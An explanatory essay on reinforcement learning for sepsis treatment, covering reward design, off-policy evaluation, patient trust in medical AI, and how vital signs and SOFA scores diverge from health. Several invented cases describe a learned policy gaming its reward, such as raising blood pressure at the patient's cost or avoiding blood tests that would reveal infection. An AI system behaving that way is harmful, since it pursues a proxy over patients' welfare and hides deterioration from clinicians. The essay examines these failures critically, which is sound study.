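# From Patient Health to Reward Functions: Trust, Clinical Measures and Reward Design in Clinical Reinforcement Learning

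## Treating patients as a reinforcement-learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by maximising a numerical reward. Its best-known successes came in games and simulated robotics, where a program can practise millions of times and mistakes do no harm. Medical researchers took it up because treatment is also a series of decisions. A doctor gives a drug, watches the response and adjusts the dose, and the outcome that matters may come weeks later. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 studies of reinforcement learning in intensive care from 2010 to 2019, 16 of which dealt with drug dosing.

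A reinforcement-learning system is trained to maximize a number that its designers define. Doctors don't work from such a number, so the designers have to create one. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describe this as translating a high-level objective, such as a patient's health, into a function of the patient's current state and the treatment given. Terms such as "state" and "function" have exact meanings here, and they are easiest to learn through one disease. Sepsis is the obvious choice because Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, calls it a recurring benchmark for the whole field.

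### Sepsis, fluids and vasopressors

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the immune system's extreme response to an infection damages the body's own organs (WHO, *Sepsis*, 2024). *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators, 2025) estimates that there were 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths that year. This was up from 14.1 million in 2019, before the Covid-19 pandemic.

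Much of the danger comes from falling blood pressure. The blood vessels widen, the circulation runs short of volume, and the organs get too little blood. Doctors treat this mainly with intravenous fluids, which restore volume, and vasopressors (norepinephrine is the usual first choice), which narrow the vessels and raise the pressure. Too much of either can do harm. Excess fluid, for example, collects in the tissues and can injure the organs.

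The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or 2.4 litres for an 80 kg patient. The panel rated the evidence for this volume as low-certainty. If blood pressure stays low, doctors give vasopressors, initially aiming for a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg. For patients who still have poor circulation after the full amount of fluid, the guidelines accept either generous or sparing use of further fluid. Doctors therefore have little guidance after the first few hours, and practice varies a great deal, which drew researchers to the problem.

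### From hospital records to states and actions

The best-known attempt is the "AI Clinician", which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built to recommend doses of both treatments (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). They took 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis from MIMIC-III (the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), an open, anonymised database of some 60,000 intensive-care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. They kept up to 72 hours of data around the onset of sepsis and divided each record into four-hour steps, so each patient has at most 18 decision points.

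At each step the patient is in a **state**, the recorded description of their condition at that moment. The AI Clinician's description began with 48 variables, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and treatment already received. When a variable had several readings within a step, the researchers averaged them (heart rate) or added them up (urine output). A clustering algorithm then sorted the descriptions into 750 groups of similar cases, and each group became one state. The system treats patients in the same state as identical. A four-hour step is long in septic shock, and an average can hide a crash and a recovery. In a later reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) conceded that the step was "quite coarse" but defended it as a first compromise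 between the data they had and the speed of the disease.

An **action** is the treatment choice at one decision point. Here it combines the total volume of fluid with the highest vasopressor dose during the four hours, each at one of five levels. The first level is no treatment, and each of the other four covers a quarter of the non-zero doses in the records.

| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose (µg per kg per minute, as norepinephrine) |
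|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

Five levels of one treatment and five of the other make 25 possible actions. The top level has no upper limit, so 600 mL and three litres of fluid count as the same action. The system does not control antibiotics, ventilation or any other treatment. Researchers still use this grid. *medR* (2026) applies the same 25 actions to 7,501 patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor database.

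A **policy** is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It is written π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. Liu and colleagues compare it to a clinical protocol, but one that can take more of the individual patient's details into account. The AI Clinician's policy amounts to a table of 750 rows, with one recommended pair of doses in each row. Doctors also have a policy in this sense, although nobody wrote it down. Researchers reconstruct it by counting how often the doctors in the records chose each of the 25 actions in each state.

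All of this rests on the **Markov assumption**, which holds that the next state depends only on the present state and the present action:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Two patients can have identical blood pressure, heart rate and blood tests even though one has had six litres of fluid since yesterday and the other has had none. A litre of fluid may help the second patient but fill the first patient's lungs. If the state leaves out the running total of fluid, the two patients look the same to the system, the Markov assumption fails, and the system learns one averaged answer for both. Riachi and colleagues point out that, in principle, this is easy to fix by including a summary of the patient's history in the state.

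Choosing how to summarize a patient's condition is the hard part. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) sorted sepsis patients into 100 states and learned a treatment policy. They then repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering, and the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states instead of 100, agreement with the original fell to 14%. The patients and the learning method stayed the same throughout, so the recommendations depended heavily on a choice that most readers of such a study would overlook.

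### Rewards, returns and action values

The **reward function** assigns a number to each state and action. In the AI Clinician, that number is zero at every step until the last, when the system receives +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if the patient had died. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues explained that they did not reward improvements in blood pressure or other short-term targets because these can worsen long-term survival, and survival "is what matters to patients". Patients also care about their health after they survive, but a survivor with lasting organ damage scores the same +100 as one who recovers fully. Similar rewards have been used beyond sepsis. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* uses +100 for discharge alive and −100 for death in a system that decides when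 to give breathless patients drugs that remove fluid.

The system maximises the **return**, which is the sum of the rewards over a patient's whole course, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

The **discount factor** γ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0.95, a reward's value falls by 5% for each four-hour step it is delayed.

Gottesman and colleagues work through a case that anyone can check by hand. Take a discount factor of 0.95, an average course of 13 steps, and a group of patients of whom 21% die. Multiplying 0.95 by itself 13 times gives about 0.513. Seen from the start of treatment, then, a survivor's +100 is worth 51.3 and a death is worth −51.3. With 79% surviving, the average return is

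0.79 × 51.3 − 0.21 × 51.3 = 0.58 × 51.3 ≈ 30.

So a value of 30 is what ordinary care earned in those records. If every patient survived and courses stayed as long as before, the average would be about 51. This ceiling helps identify implausible estimates. For example, a statistical model in the same study valued a learned policy at 70, which would require no deaths and stays of roughly half the usual length.

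Choosing the discount factor involves a medical judgment, because it sets how much less a late death counts than an early one. At 0.95, a death at step 5 counts as −77 and a death at step 18 as −40, so a policy can raise its return by delaying deaths without preventing any. Komorowski and colleagues chose 0.99 for the AI Clinician so that late deaths would count nearly as much as early ones (the same two deaths then count as −95 and −83). Using 0.99 in the worked example raises the average return from 30 to about 51, even though the same patients live and die, so returns from studies with different discount factors are not comparable.

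One more quantity connects the distant outcome to the decision at hand. The **action value**, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. It obeys a simple recursion:

$$Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

where s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the expected return from there onwards. Here is an invented example. A patient with low blood pressure can have more fluid or a vasopressor. After fluid, there is a 70% chance of reaching a state worth 40 and a 30% chance of one worth 10, an average of 31. After the vasopressor, the chances are 60% for a state worth 50 and 40% for a state worth 0, an average of 30. The immediate reward is zero either way. With a discount factor of 0.95, Q is 29.5 for the fluid and 28.5 for the vasopressor, and the best policy gives fluid. Nobody had to score the fluid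 itself as good or bad, because its value came backwards from the survival and death of patients who later passed through those states.

The AI Clinician's designers estimated these chances for real patients by counting how often each state followed each combination of state and action in four-fifths of their MIMIC-III admissions. They excluded any transition that occurred fewer than five times. They then computed a policy using policy iteration, which starts with a random policy, computes its values, switches every state to the action with the highest Q, and repeats until nothing changes.

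### Learning without touching a patient

A program that learns a game improves by exploring, which includes occasionally making a random move to see what happens. In intensive care, the equivalent would be giving a patient a random dose of norepinephrine. Clinical researchers therefore rely mostly on **offline reinforcement learning**, in which the system learns only from past records. The same restriction applies to testing. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), which uses the 25-action task, rules out online evaluation because its researchers do not test on live patients.

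The drawback is that the records contain only the results of what doctors did. If no doctor ever withheld vasopressors from patients in a certain state, the data hold no evidence about withholding them. Komorowski and colleagues therefore let the AI Clinician choose only among actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, it recommended a treatment that more than 5% of the patients in the training data had received. The system can therefore pick out the best of existing practice but cannot discover a treatment that nobody has tried.

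To compare a new policy with the doctors' decisions, **off-policy evaluation** uses records of those decisions to estimate the return the new policy would have produced. The most common approach is importance weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment better matches the new policy. At each step, the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded action is divided by the doctors' probability of choosing it. The patient's weight is the product of these ratios over all steps. For example, a patient's treatment might have two steps, with doctors choosing the recorded dose half the time in the first state and a fifth of the time in the second. If the new policy would always choose both doses, the weight is (1 ÷ 0.5) × (1 ÷ 0.2) = 10, so this patient counts as ten. If the new policy would never choose one of the doses, the weight is zero. The estimate is the weighted average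 of the patients' returns, but for long courses of treatment it can depend on very few patients.

The AI Clinician did well by this method. Komorowski and colleagues estimated a median value of 84.5 for its policy, against 56.9 for the doctors', on a second database of 79,073 admissions to 128 American hospitals. It recommended less fluid on average than doctors gave, and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% under the doctors. No patient in the study received a dose on its advice. Its designers called it a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Zhao argues more generally that a high score on historical data is not evidence that a policy will improve care.

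The score measures success at earning +100s and avoiding −100s, and people chose those numbers. Riachi and colleagues start with a patient who trusts that the practitioner is trying to improve their health. Practitioners follow progress towards that aim through clinical measures such as vital signs and test results, and a designer draws on the same aim and measures to write a reward function. The system then learns a policy that maximises the reward, and somebody has to check whether that policy serves the patient. A designer who knows the medicine well can still go wrong at any of these steps.

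## What patients trust a clinician to aim for, and what a learning system has instead

Riachi and colleagues describe trust in a practitioner's motive, meaning the patient's belief that the practitioner wants them to get better. A patient can hold this belief without believing that the practitioner's doses are usually right, and vice versa. A learning system can at best justify confidence in its doses, and philosophers disagree about how much a patient loses if that confidence is all they have.

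### Trust and reliance

Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that people rely on one another in many ways that fall short of trust. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will, and that person can betray it. Her first attempt at a definition was "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

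Trusting someone usually means giving them some discretion. Baier argues that even a child sent to post a letter has some, because if the mailbox is sealed, the parent trusts the child to bring the letter home rather than leave it on the ledge. The child can do so because he knows what the errand was for. Surgeons get far more discretion, since patients must let them decide how to fix what is wrong.

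In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) concluded from accounts like Baier's that patients can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it, because it has no good will towards them and no motivation of any kind. It also can't take the blame if it makes a wrong diagnosis and the patient dies, so people will hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible. Hatherley cites the political theorist Russell Hardin, who wrote that he would not "trust a fully programmed automaton" in the usual sense, even one programmed to discover his interests and try to serve them. Reward designers in medicine hope to build something close to that automaton.

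This matters little while AI is a tool like a stethoscope, because patients still trust the doctor who interprets it. Hatherley worries that if AI systems outperformed doctors, doctors would have a duty to defer to them, and patients would then depend on something they cannot trust.

### Replies to Hatherley

Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies that the question may not matter, because patients mostly care whether a system's outputs are accurate and consistent. On this view, it is misguided to fault a machine for lacking good will. Mainz adds that at least one philosophical account, by Mark Coeckelbergh, allows for trustworthy machines, because it requires only that people believe the machine will do what it is supposed to do. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025) reports that an expert panel also settled on a definition a machine can meet, in which trusting medical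 AI means giving it discretionary power over a specific task.

Mainz also rejects Hatherley's claim that a patient's trust creates duties. In his example, a Jehovah's Witness refuses a life-saving blood transfusion from his daughter and trusts his doctor not to tell his wife that it was possible. Mainz finds it implausible that this trust alone could morally oblige the doctor to keep quiet. If he is right, designers' duty to choose a sound reward does not depend on whether patients trust them or even know of them.

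Reliability is a good reason to trust a diagnosis, because a biopsy may later show whether it was right. It is a weaker reason to trust a treatment recommendation, because hospital records don't show which dose would have been best. A policy like the AI Clinician's can reliably earn reward, but whether that helps the patient depends on what its designers chose to reward.

Perhaps patients should instead trust those designers, or the hospital that bought the system. Hatherley sets aside trust in institutions, but Baier's account allows for it, since she counts firms and nations among the parties people can trust. This seems to me the most promising reply. Its weakness is that the designers use their discretion when they write the reward function, long before the system treats anyone, and they won't be at the bedside when a patient arrives for whom that function is wrong.

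### A blood-pressure target at the bedside

In an invented case, a 70-year-old woman with septic shock has a mean arterial pressure of 61 mmHg on a moderate dose of norepinephrine. She is awake and passing urine. The usual target is 65, so her doctor doubles the dose, and the pressure rises to 67. Over the next few hours her fingertips turn cold and blue, her heartbeat becomes irregular and her urine output falls. The drug has narrowed her vessels so much that they are cutting off the blood the higher pressure was meant to deliver. The doctor lowers the dose and accepts a pressure of 61. The target was only a means of keeping her organs supplied with blood, so the doctor has no reason to pursue it once it stops doing that.

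Now suppose that a policy controls the dose, and that its designers gave it 1 point for every four-hour step with a pressure of at least 65 and nothing otherwise. At the higher dose the patient meets the target in 90% of steps, and at the lower dose in 30%. The next 24 hours contain six steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, a point at every step would add up to about 5.3, so the expected returns are:

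- higher dose: 0.9 × 5.3 ≈ 4.8
- lower dose: 0.3 × 5.3 ≈ 1.6

The policy picks the higher dose. Adding the colour of her fingers to the state would not change this, because the policy would use that information only to predict later blood pressures. Even if the higher dose killed every such patient after 12 hours, the three steps before death would earn about 2.6, still more than 1.6.

A longer horizon would count against that last result because dead patients earn no more points. A large penalty for death, which any sensible designer would add, would reverse the result. But a reward for survival alone, like the AI Clinician's, would still not depend on whether she loses her fingers. Someone has to notice each thing the reward leaves out and rewrite it, whereas her doctor made the correction by looking at her hand.

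Even a well-meaning doctor may lack skill, or be too tired to look at the hand at all. Some targets have harmed patients on average in clinical trials, in ways that no doctor could have seen from treating one patient. Baier also warns that discretion lets bad professionals pass off negligence or malice as an honest judgement that turned out badly. A learned policy has no malice, but it can still leave harm undetected. Riachi and colleagues give the example of a system that also decides which tests to order, and might avoid regular blood tests because evidence of a worsening infection would lower its reward.

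The obvious safeguard is to have the system advise and the doctor decide. The doctor's motive then guides treatment again, but only if the doctor is willing to overrule the advice. Researchers have begun to test this willingness in experiments.

### Whose aims a reward can carry

Doctors have an obligation, which Hatherley calls fiduciary, to use their power over sick people in the service of those patients. A reward function has no comparable restriction and can include anything its designers can measure. Riachi and colleagues mention length of stay and total treatment cost as goals designers may want to add to survival. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning for running the hospital itself, including bed allocation, staff scheduling and emergency triage. A patient may care most about walking again, the hospital about freeing the bed, and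 the insurer about the bill. Clinicians have interests too, and a system rewarded for agreeing with their past decisions would learn their habits as well as their judgement.

These aims usually coincide, since a patient who recovers quickly also leaves early and costs less. This makes it hard to tell which aim a system is serving. In another invented case, a patient has a 97% chance of survival if she leaves intensive care today and 98% if she stays two more days. With +100 for survival and −100 for death, and ignoring discounting, leaving is worth 94 and staying is worth 96, so the system recommends that she stay. If the hospital subtracts 2 points for each extra day, the value of staying falls to 92, and the system recommends that she leave.

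She hears only that she is ready for the ward. Other recommendations won't reveal the difference between the two systems, because both give the same advice for every patient who would gain a lot from staying and every patient who would do worse by staying. Showing her the numbers behind the advice wouldn't help either, since 94 and 92 are already in the hospital's units. She could ask a doctor whether the hospital needs the bed. The doctor might be under the same pressure, or might answer dishonestly, but would at least know what she was asking about. A doctor who is passing on the system's advice may never have seen the reward function. It is therefore reasonable that hesitancy about medical AI extends to the people who create the tools, as *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* describes.

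### What patients tell surveys

People tend to trust doctors more than the systems doctors work in. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025) surveyed 596 people in Singapore. Half had "a lot" of trust in physicians, while 32% had as much trust in the health care system. About half (51%) had some or a lot of fear that AI would unintentionally harm people.

*Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) reports a mid-2023 survey of 2,039 US adults, in which 65.8% had low trust in their health care system to use AI responsibly and 57.7% had low trust that it would make sure an AI tool did not harm them. People with high general trust in the health system had about four times the odds of giving a trusting answer to either question. People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care were less trusting on both.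 Knowing that AI tools can make treatment recommendations to doctors made no significant difference. People's answers seem to depend more on how the health system has treated them than on what they know about AI.

Patients are more favourable to AI when a doctor stays in charge. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Only 43.6% had much or very much trust in AI to give information about their diagnosis. For making a diagnosis, 72.9% wanted AI and physicians to work together with physicians making the final decision, and 4.4% wanted AI to do it alone. Patients found the survey forms in waiting rooms or got them from staff, so the sample doesn't represent all patients. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence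 decision support tools* (2026) reports a survey of 313 American patients, in which 82% emphasised clinician oversight and 92% emphasised transparency.

More recent American figures are no more encouraging. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 47% expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors and 10% expected it to improve it. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports from the same survey that 72% thought it extremely or very important for providers to tell them about any use of AI in their care. Yet 46% were not sure whether a provider had ever used it on them. Another 16% knew that one had, but only 22% of that group felt they understood extremely or very well how it was used. In a separate poll covered by HealthDay's *Americans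 may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026), 42% were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024.

Survey results on patients' comfort with AI probably depend a great deal on wording. In October 2026, Handler, Nair and colleagues reported in *Your doctor may already be using AI* that one in four Americans are comfortable with their doctor using AI. A month later, Thompson reported in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* that most respondents were comfortable with AI weighing in on their care as long as human oversight remained.

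These surveys offer very little to someone designing a reward. "AI" in their questions can mean anything from a scheduling program to a system that reads scans, and patients may distrust it because they fear errors or surveillance as easily as because they doubt its aims. A patient who wants the doctor to make the final decision may assume that the doctor knows what the system maximises. High trust does not show that a reward is sound either, since patients can be wrong about a system whose reward they have never seen.

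One question from Busch and colleagues does come close to reward design, because it asked patients to choose between kinds of diagnostic error. Of those patients, 46.5% preferred an AI that almost never misses a diagnosis but often gives false alarms, 36.3% preferred one that almost never gives a false alarm but sometimes misses a diagnosis, and 17.2% wanted the two errors to be about equally common. No option had a majority, and a designer would still need to know how many false alarms are as bad as one missed diagnosis.

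## How vital signs, tests and scores track health, and when they stop

For the woman with cold fingers, a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg stood for an adequate supply of blood to her organs. Every number on an intensive-care chart similarly stands for some part of the patient's condition. A reward function can only use what is on the chart, so its designer needs to know how closely each number tracks the patient's condition and what can make the two diverge.

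### What the numbers indicate

**Mean arterial pressure** is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. It is roughly the flow of blood from the heart multiplied by the resistance of the vessels, so the same pressure can come from very different combinations of flow and resistance. Suppose a patient's heart pumps 6 litres a minute against a resistance of 10 units, giving a pressure of 60. A drug then narrows the vessels, which raises the resistance to 13, and the greater load on the heart reduces the flow to 5 litres a minute. The pressure rises to 65 even though the flow has fallen by a sixth.

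Cells release more **lactate** when they are short of oxygen. Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues (2023) note in *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* that lactate is related to illness and death in almost every critically ill patient, and that a fall early in treatment generally means the treatment is working. But lactate changes slowly and can stay high after the circulation has recovered. Liver disease and some drugs also raise it.

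**Oxygen saturation** is the share of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. It shows whether the lungs are oxygenating the blood properly, but not how much blood reaches the tissues. A patient who has lost half their haemoglobin can still have a saturation of 98%.

**Glucose** rises under the stress of severe illness, so a high level is partly a sign of how ill the patient is. A very low level is dangerous in itself because the brain depends on glucose.

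### How SOFA is added up

The SOFA score, which an expert group published in 1996 to describe organ failure over time, combines several such measures. It rates each of six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe failure), usually using the worst values in 24 hours, and adds up the points. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) stress in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* that the designers of the SOFA score meant it to describe organ dysfunction, not to predict death, although it turned out to be strongly associated with death.

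In October 2025 a large international group published a revision, SOFA-2, in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). SOFA-2 keeps the six organ systems and the 0 to 24 range but changes many thresholds and adds modern treatments. The group considered adding the gut and the immune system but found no satisfactory way to score either.

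| Organ system | Main measure | 4 points in the original | 4 points in SOFA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen pressure in arterial blood ÷ fraction of oxygen breathed in | 100 mmHg or less, with breathing support | 75 mmHg or less, with advanced breathing support, or an artificial lung |
| Circulation | Blood pressure and drugs that support it | Norepinephrine above 0.1 µg/kg/min | Norepinephrine plus epinephrine above 0.4 µg/kg/min, or mechanical support |
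| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale (15 is fully alert, 3 is unresponsive) | Below 6 | 3–5 |
| Liver | Bilirubin | Above 12 mg/dL | Above 12 mg/dL |
| Kidneys | Creatinine and urine output | Creatinine above 5 mg/dL, or under 200 mL of urine a day | Receiving dialysis, or meeting the criteria for it |
| Clotting | Platelets | 20,000 per µL or fewer | 50,000 per µL or fewer |

(The circulation row leaves out some combinations of drugs.)

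A hypothetical patient on a ventilator has an oxygen ratio of 180, norepinephrine at 0.15, a coma score of 14, bilirubin of 1.5, creatinine of 2.5 and 90,000 platelets. In the order of the table, the original SOFA score is 3 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 13, and the SOFA-2 score is 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 10. In an American database of 289,000 patients, Ranzani and colleagues found that SOFA-2 was lower than the original score for 40% of patients, typically by 3 points, and higher for 11%.

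Both versions separate survivors from non-survivors fairly well. In a random pair of patients, one who died in intensive care and one who survived, the patient who died had the higher first-day score about 79% of the time with SOFA-2 and 77% with the original (counting ties as half). Outcomes still vary a lot among patients with the same score. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* (Ono, Uchino and colleagues, 2026) used 134,528 Japanese admissions to form three groups of 15,898 patients matched on SOFA-2 score. In the group whose original score was at least 2 points higher than their SOFA-2 score, 9.0% died in intensive care, compared with 5.0% in the group whose original score was at least 2 points lower. When the researchers matched patients on the original score instead, those with higher SOFA-2 scores died more often, so each version picks up some differences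 in risk that the other misses.

Adding the points up also assumes that a point means the same in every organ. *Validity of the total SOFA score in patients ≥ 80 years old* (Polok, Fronczek and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 3,813 patients in 22 countries, using the original score. The odds of dying in intensive care were 4.5 times as high for patients with 4 points for the brain as for those with 0, and 1.9 times as high for patients with 4 points for the circulation as for those with 0. Patients with 2 points for the circulation had lower odds of death than patients with none. Patients get those 2 points for receiving a low dose of dopamine or any dose of dobutamine, drugs that doctors now give to few patients and for particular reasons. A reward for each point of improvement in SOFA would still count every point equally.

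### When the instrument errs

Hospitals usually estimate oxygen saturation with a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines red and infrared light through a finger and compares how much of each the blood absorbs. Skin pigment interferes with this measurement. In an experiment on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that pigment made the absorption of red light less sensitive to changes in oxygen. An earlier study in the New England Journal of Medicine, which the teaching case *The Silent Saboteur* summarises, found that 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients had a true saturation below 88% while the oximeter showed 92–96%.

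Studies of this kind often used race as a stand-in for skin colour. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, instead measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer in 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units. They compared 11,018 oximeter readings with blood samples taken at the same moment. On average, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin than lighter skin. Because decisions depend on thresholds, even a small shift near a threshold moves many patients across it. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters still showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of readings on darker skin and 1.2% to 26.9% on lighter skin, depending on the oximeter model.

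Martin and colleagues tested five cheap fingertip oximeters that the NHS had issued for home use during the Covid-19 pandemic, not the ones built into intensive-care monitors, so their exact figures don't carry over to hospital databases. But the direction of the error matches the earlier hospital findings. More data would not remove the error, because a system that learns from oximeter readings alone has no access to the true oxygen level. If its reward included a point for every reading above 94%, it would earn that point more often for dark-skinned patients who were short of oxygen than for light-skinned patients who were equally short of it.

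### Selective and stale measurements

Monitors record heart rate continuously, but staff have to order blood tests, and they order more for patients who worry them. Ranzani and colleagues could calculate a total score for 1,002,956 patients by counting missing values as normal, and 9.5% of those patients died in intensive care. Only 116,481 patients had a complete set of measurements, and 19.3% of them died, compared with about 8% of the rest, by subtraction. The researchers suggest that staff collected fuller data on the most severely ill.

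Counting a missing test as normal can be reasonable. Moreno and colleagues report that bilirubin is the value most often missing from SOFA, usually because the doctor assumes that it is normal and doesn't measure it. That judgement is often right. But the convention works only while doctors keep ordering tests for the same reasons. If a hospital began testing everyone, or let a learned policy order the tests, a missing bilirubin would no longer mean that a doctor had looked at the patient and seen no sign of liver trouble.

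After the first day, SOFA-2 replaces a missing value with the last recorded one, on the assumption that staff who don't repeat a test probably think the patient is stable. Reinforcement-learning researchers also carry old values forward. *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) did this at two-hour steps, then estimated the values that were still missing.

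Filling gaps with the last reading can lead a system to attribute a decline to the wrong treatment. Suppose a patient's lactate is 2 at 08:00, she starts to deteriorate at 10:00, and nobody repeats the test until 20:00, when it is 6. With four-hour steps, the record shows a lactate of 2 at 12:00 and 16:00, then 6 at 20:00. The dose given at 16:00 therefore appears to have caused a decline that began six hours earlier. If the doctor gave that dose because the patient looked worse, the system learns to treat a reasonable response to deterioration as its cause. *medR* partly addresses this by giving older readings less weight in the reward, since a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is poor evidence that a patient is stable now.

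### Treatment inside the score

In the original SOFA, a patient with a mean arterial pressure of 75 on a small dose of norepinephrine gets 3 points for circulation. A patient with a pressure of 45 and no drugs is in far more danger but gets only 1 point, because every untreated pressure below 70 counts the same.

Counting the drug makes sense because, once a patient is on norepinephrine, the pressure mostly shows that the dose is high enough, and the dose shows how much help the circulation needs. Moreno and colleagues write that the variables in the score should ideally be independent of therapy, but that this may not be possible for the circulation and the lungs. The score works acceptably as a description because doctors normally treat a pressure of 45, so few patients stay in the second group for long.

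A policy that controls the drug can break that link. If it stops norepinephrine in a patient with a pressure of 66 on a dose of 0.12, and the pressure falls to 52, the original SOFA circulation score improves from 4 points to 1. The SOFA-2 score improves from 2 points to 1, so the revision shrinks the false gain at this dose. At a dose above 0.4, stopping the drug would still take the SOFA-2 score from 4 to 1. SOFA-2 also has a separate scale that gives more points for lower untreated pressures, but it applies only where the drugs are unavailable or doctors have decided to limit treatment.

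Dialysis causes a similar problem for the kidney score. It removes creatinine from the blood, so it can lower a patient's creatinine points in the original SOFA even if the kidneys haven't recovered. SOFA-2 avoids this by giving 4 points to everyone on dialysis for kidney failure. The score then depends on when doctors start dialysis, which *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* notes may vary between centres. A patient with a creatinine of 3 can have 4 points in a hospital that starts dialysis early but 2 in one that waits.

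The time step also matters, because researchers validated SOFA on daily values and some of its criteria, such as urine output, need many hours of observation. If a system recalculates the score every two or four hours, most of the changes will come from drug doses and breathing support, which staff control directly.

### Better numbers, more deaths

Even an accurate, up-to-date measure that doesn't include treatment as a component can mislead if a treatment improves it in a way that doesn't help the patient. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance so that the groups are alike at the start.

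After a heart attack, patients who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress these beats, expecting to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. It first gave the drugs to every candidate, then randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Most of the excess deaths were from disturbances of heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

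The second case is the drug 546C88, tested in septic shock. In sepsis the body makes too much nitric oxide, which relaxes the blood vessels, and 546C88 blocks the enzyme that produces it. In an earlier trial of 312 patients, shock resolved within 72 hours in 40% of those on the drug and 24% of those on placebo. López, Lorente and colleagues (2004) then ran a larger double-blind trial in which staff adjusted the infusion to keep mean arterial pressure between 70 and 90 mmHg while trying to withdraw other vasopressors. The drug raised blood pressure as intended, but the trial stopped early, after 797 patients, because 59% of those on the drug had died by day 28, against 49% on placebo. Heart and circulatory failure caused a larger share of the deaths in the drug group. The drug was known to reduce the heart's output as it narrowed the vessels, as in the arithmetic above, but the trial could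 not establish that this killed patients.

A blood pressure of 75 on 546C88 evidently did not mean the same for a patient's health as a pressure of 75 on standard treatment. Zhang and colleagues' system for brain injury cannot distinguish between such cases, because its actions are ranges of blood pressure and temperature, with no record of how doctors achieved them.

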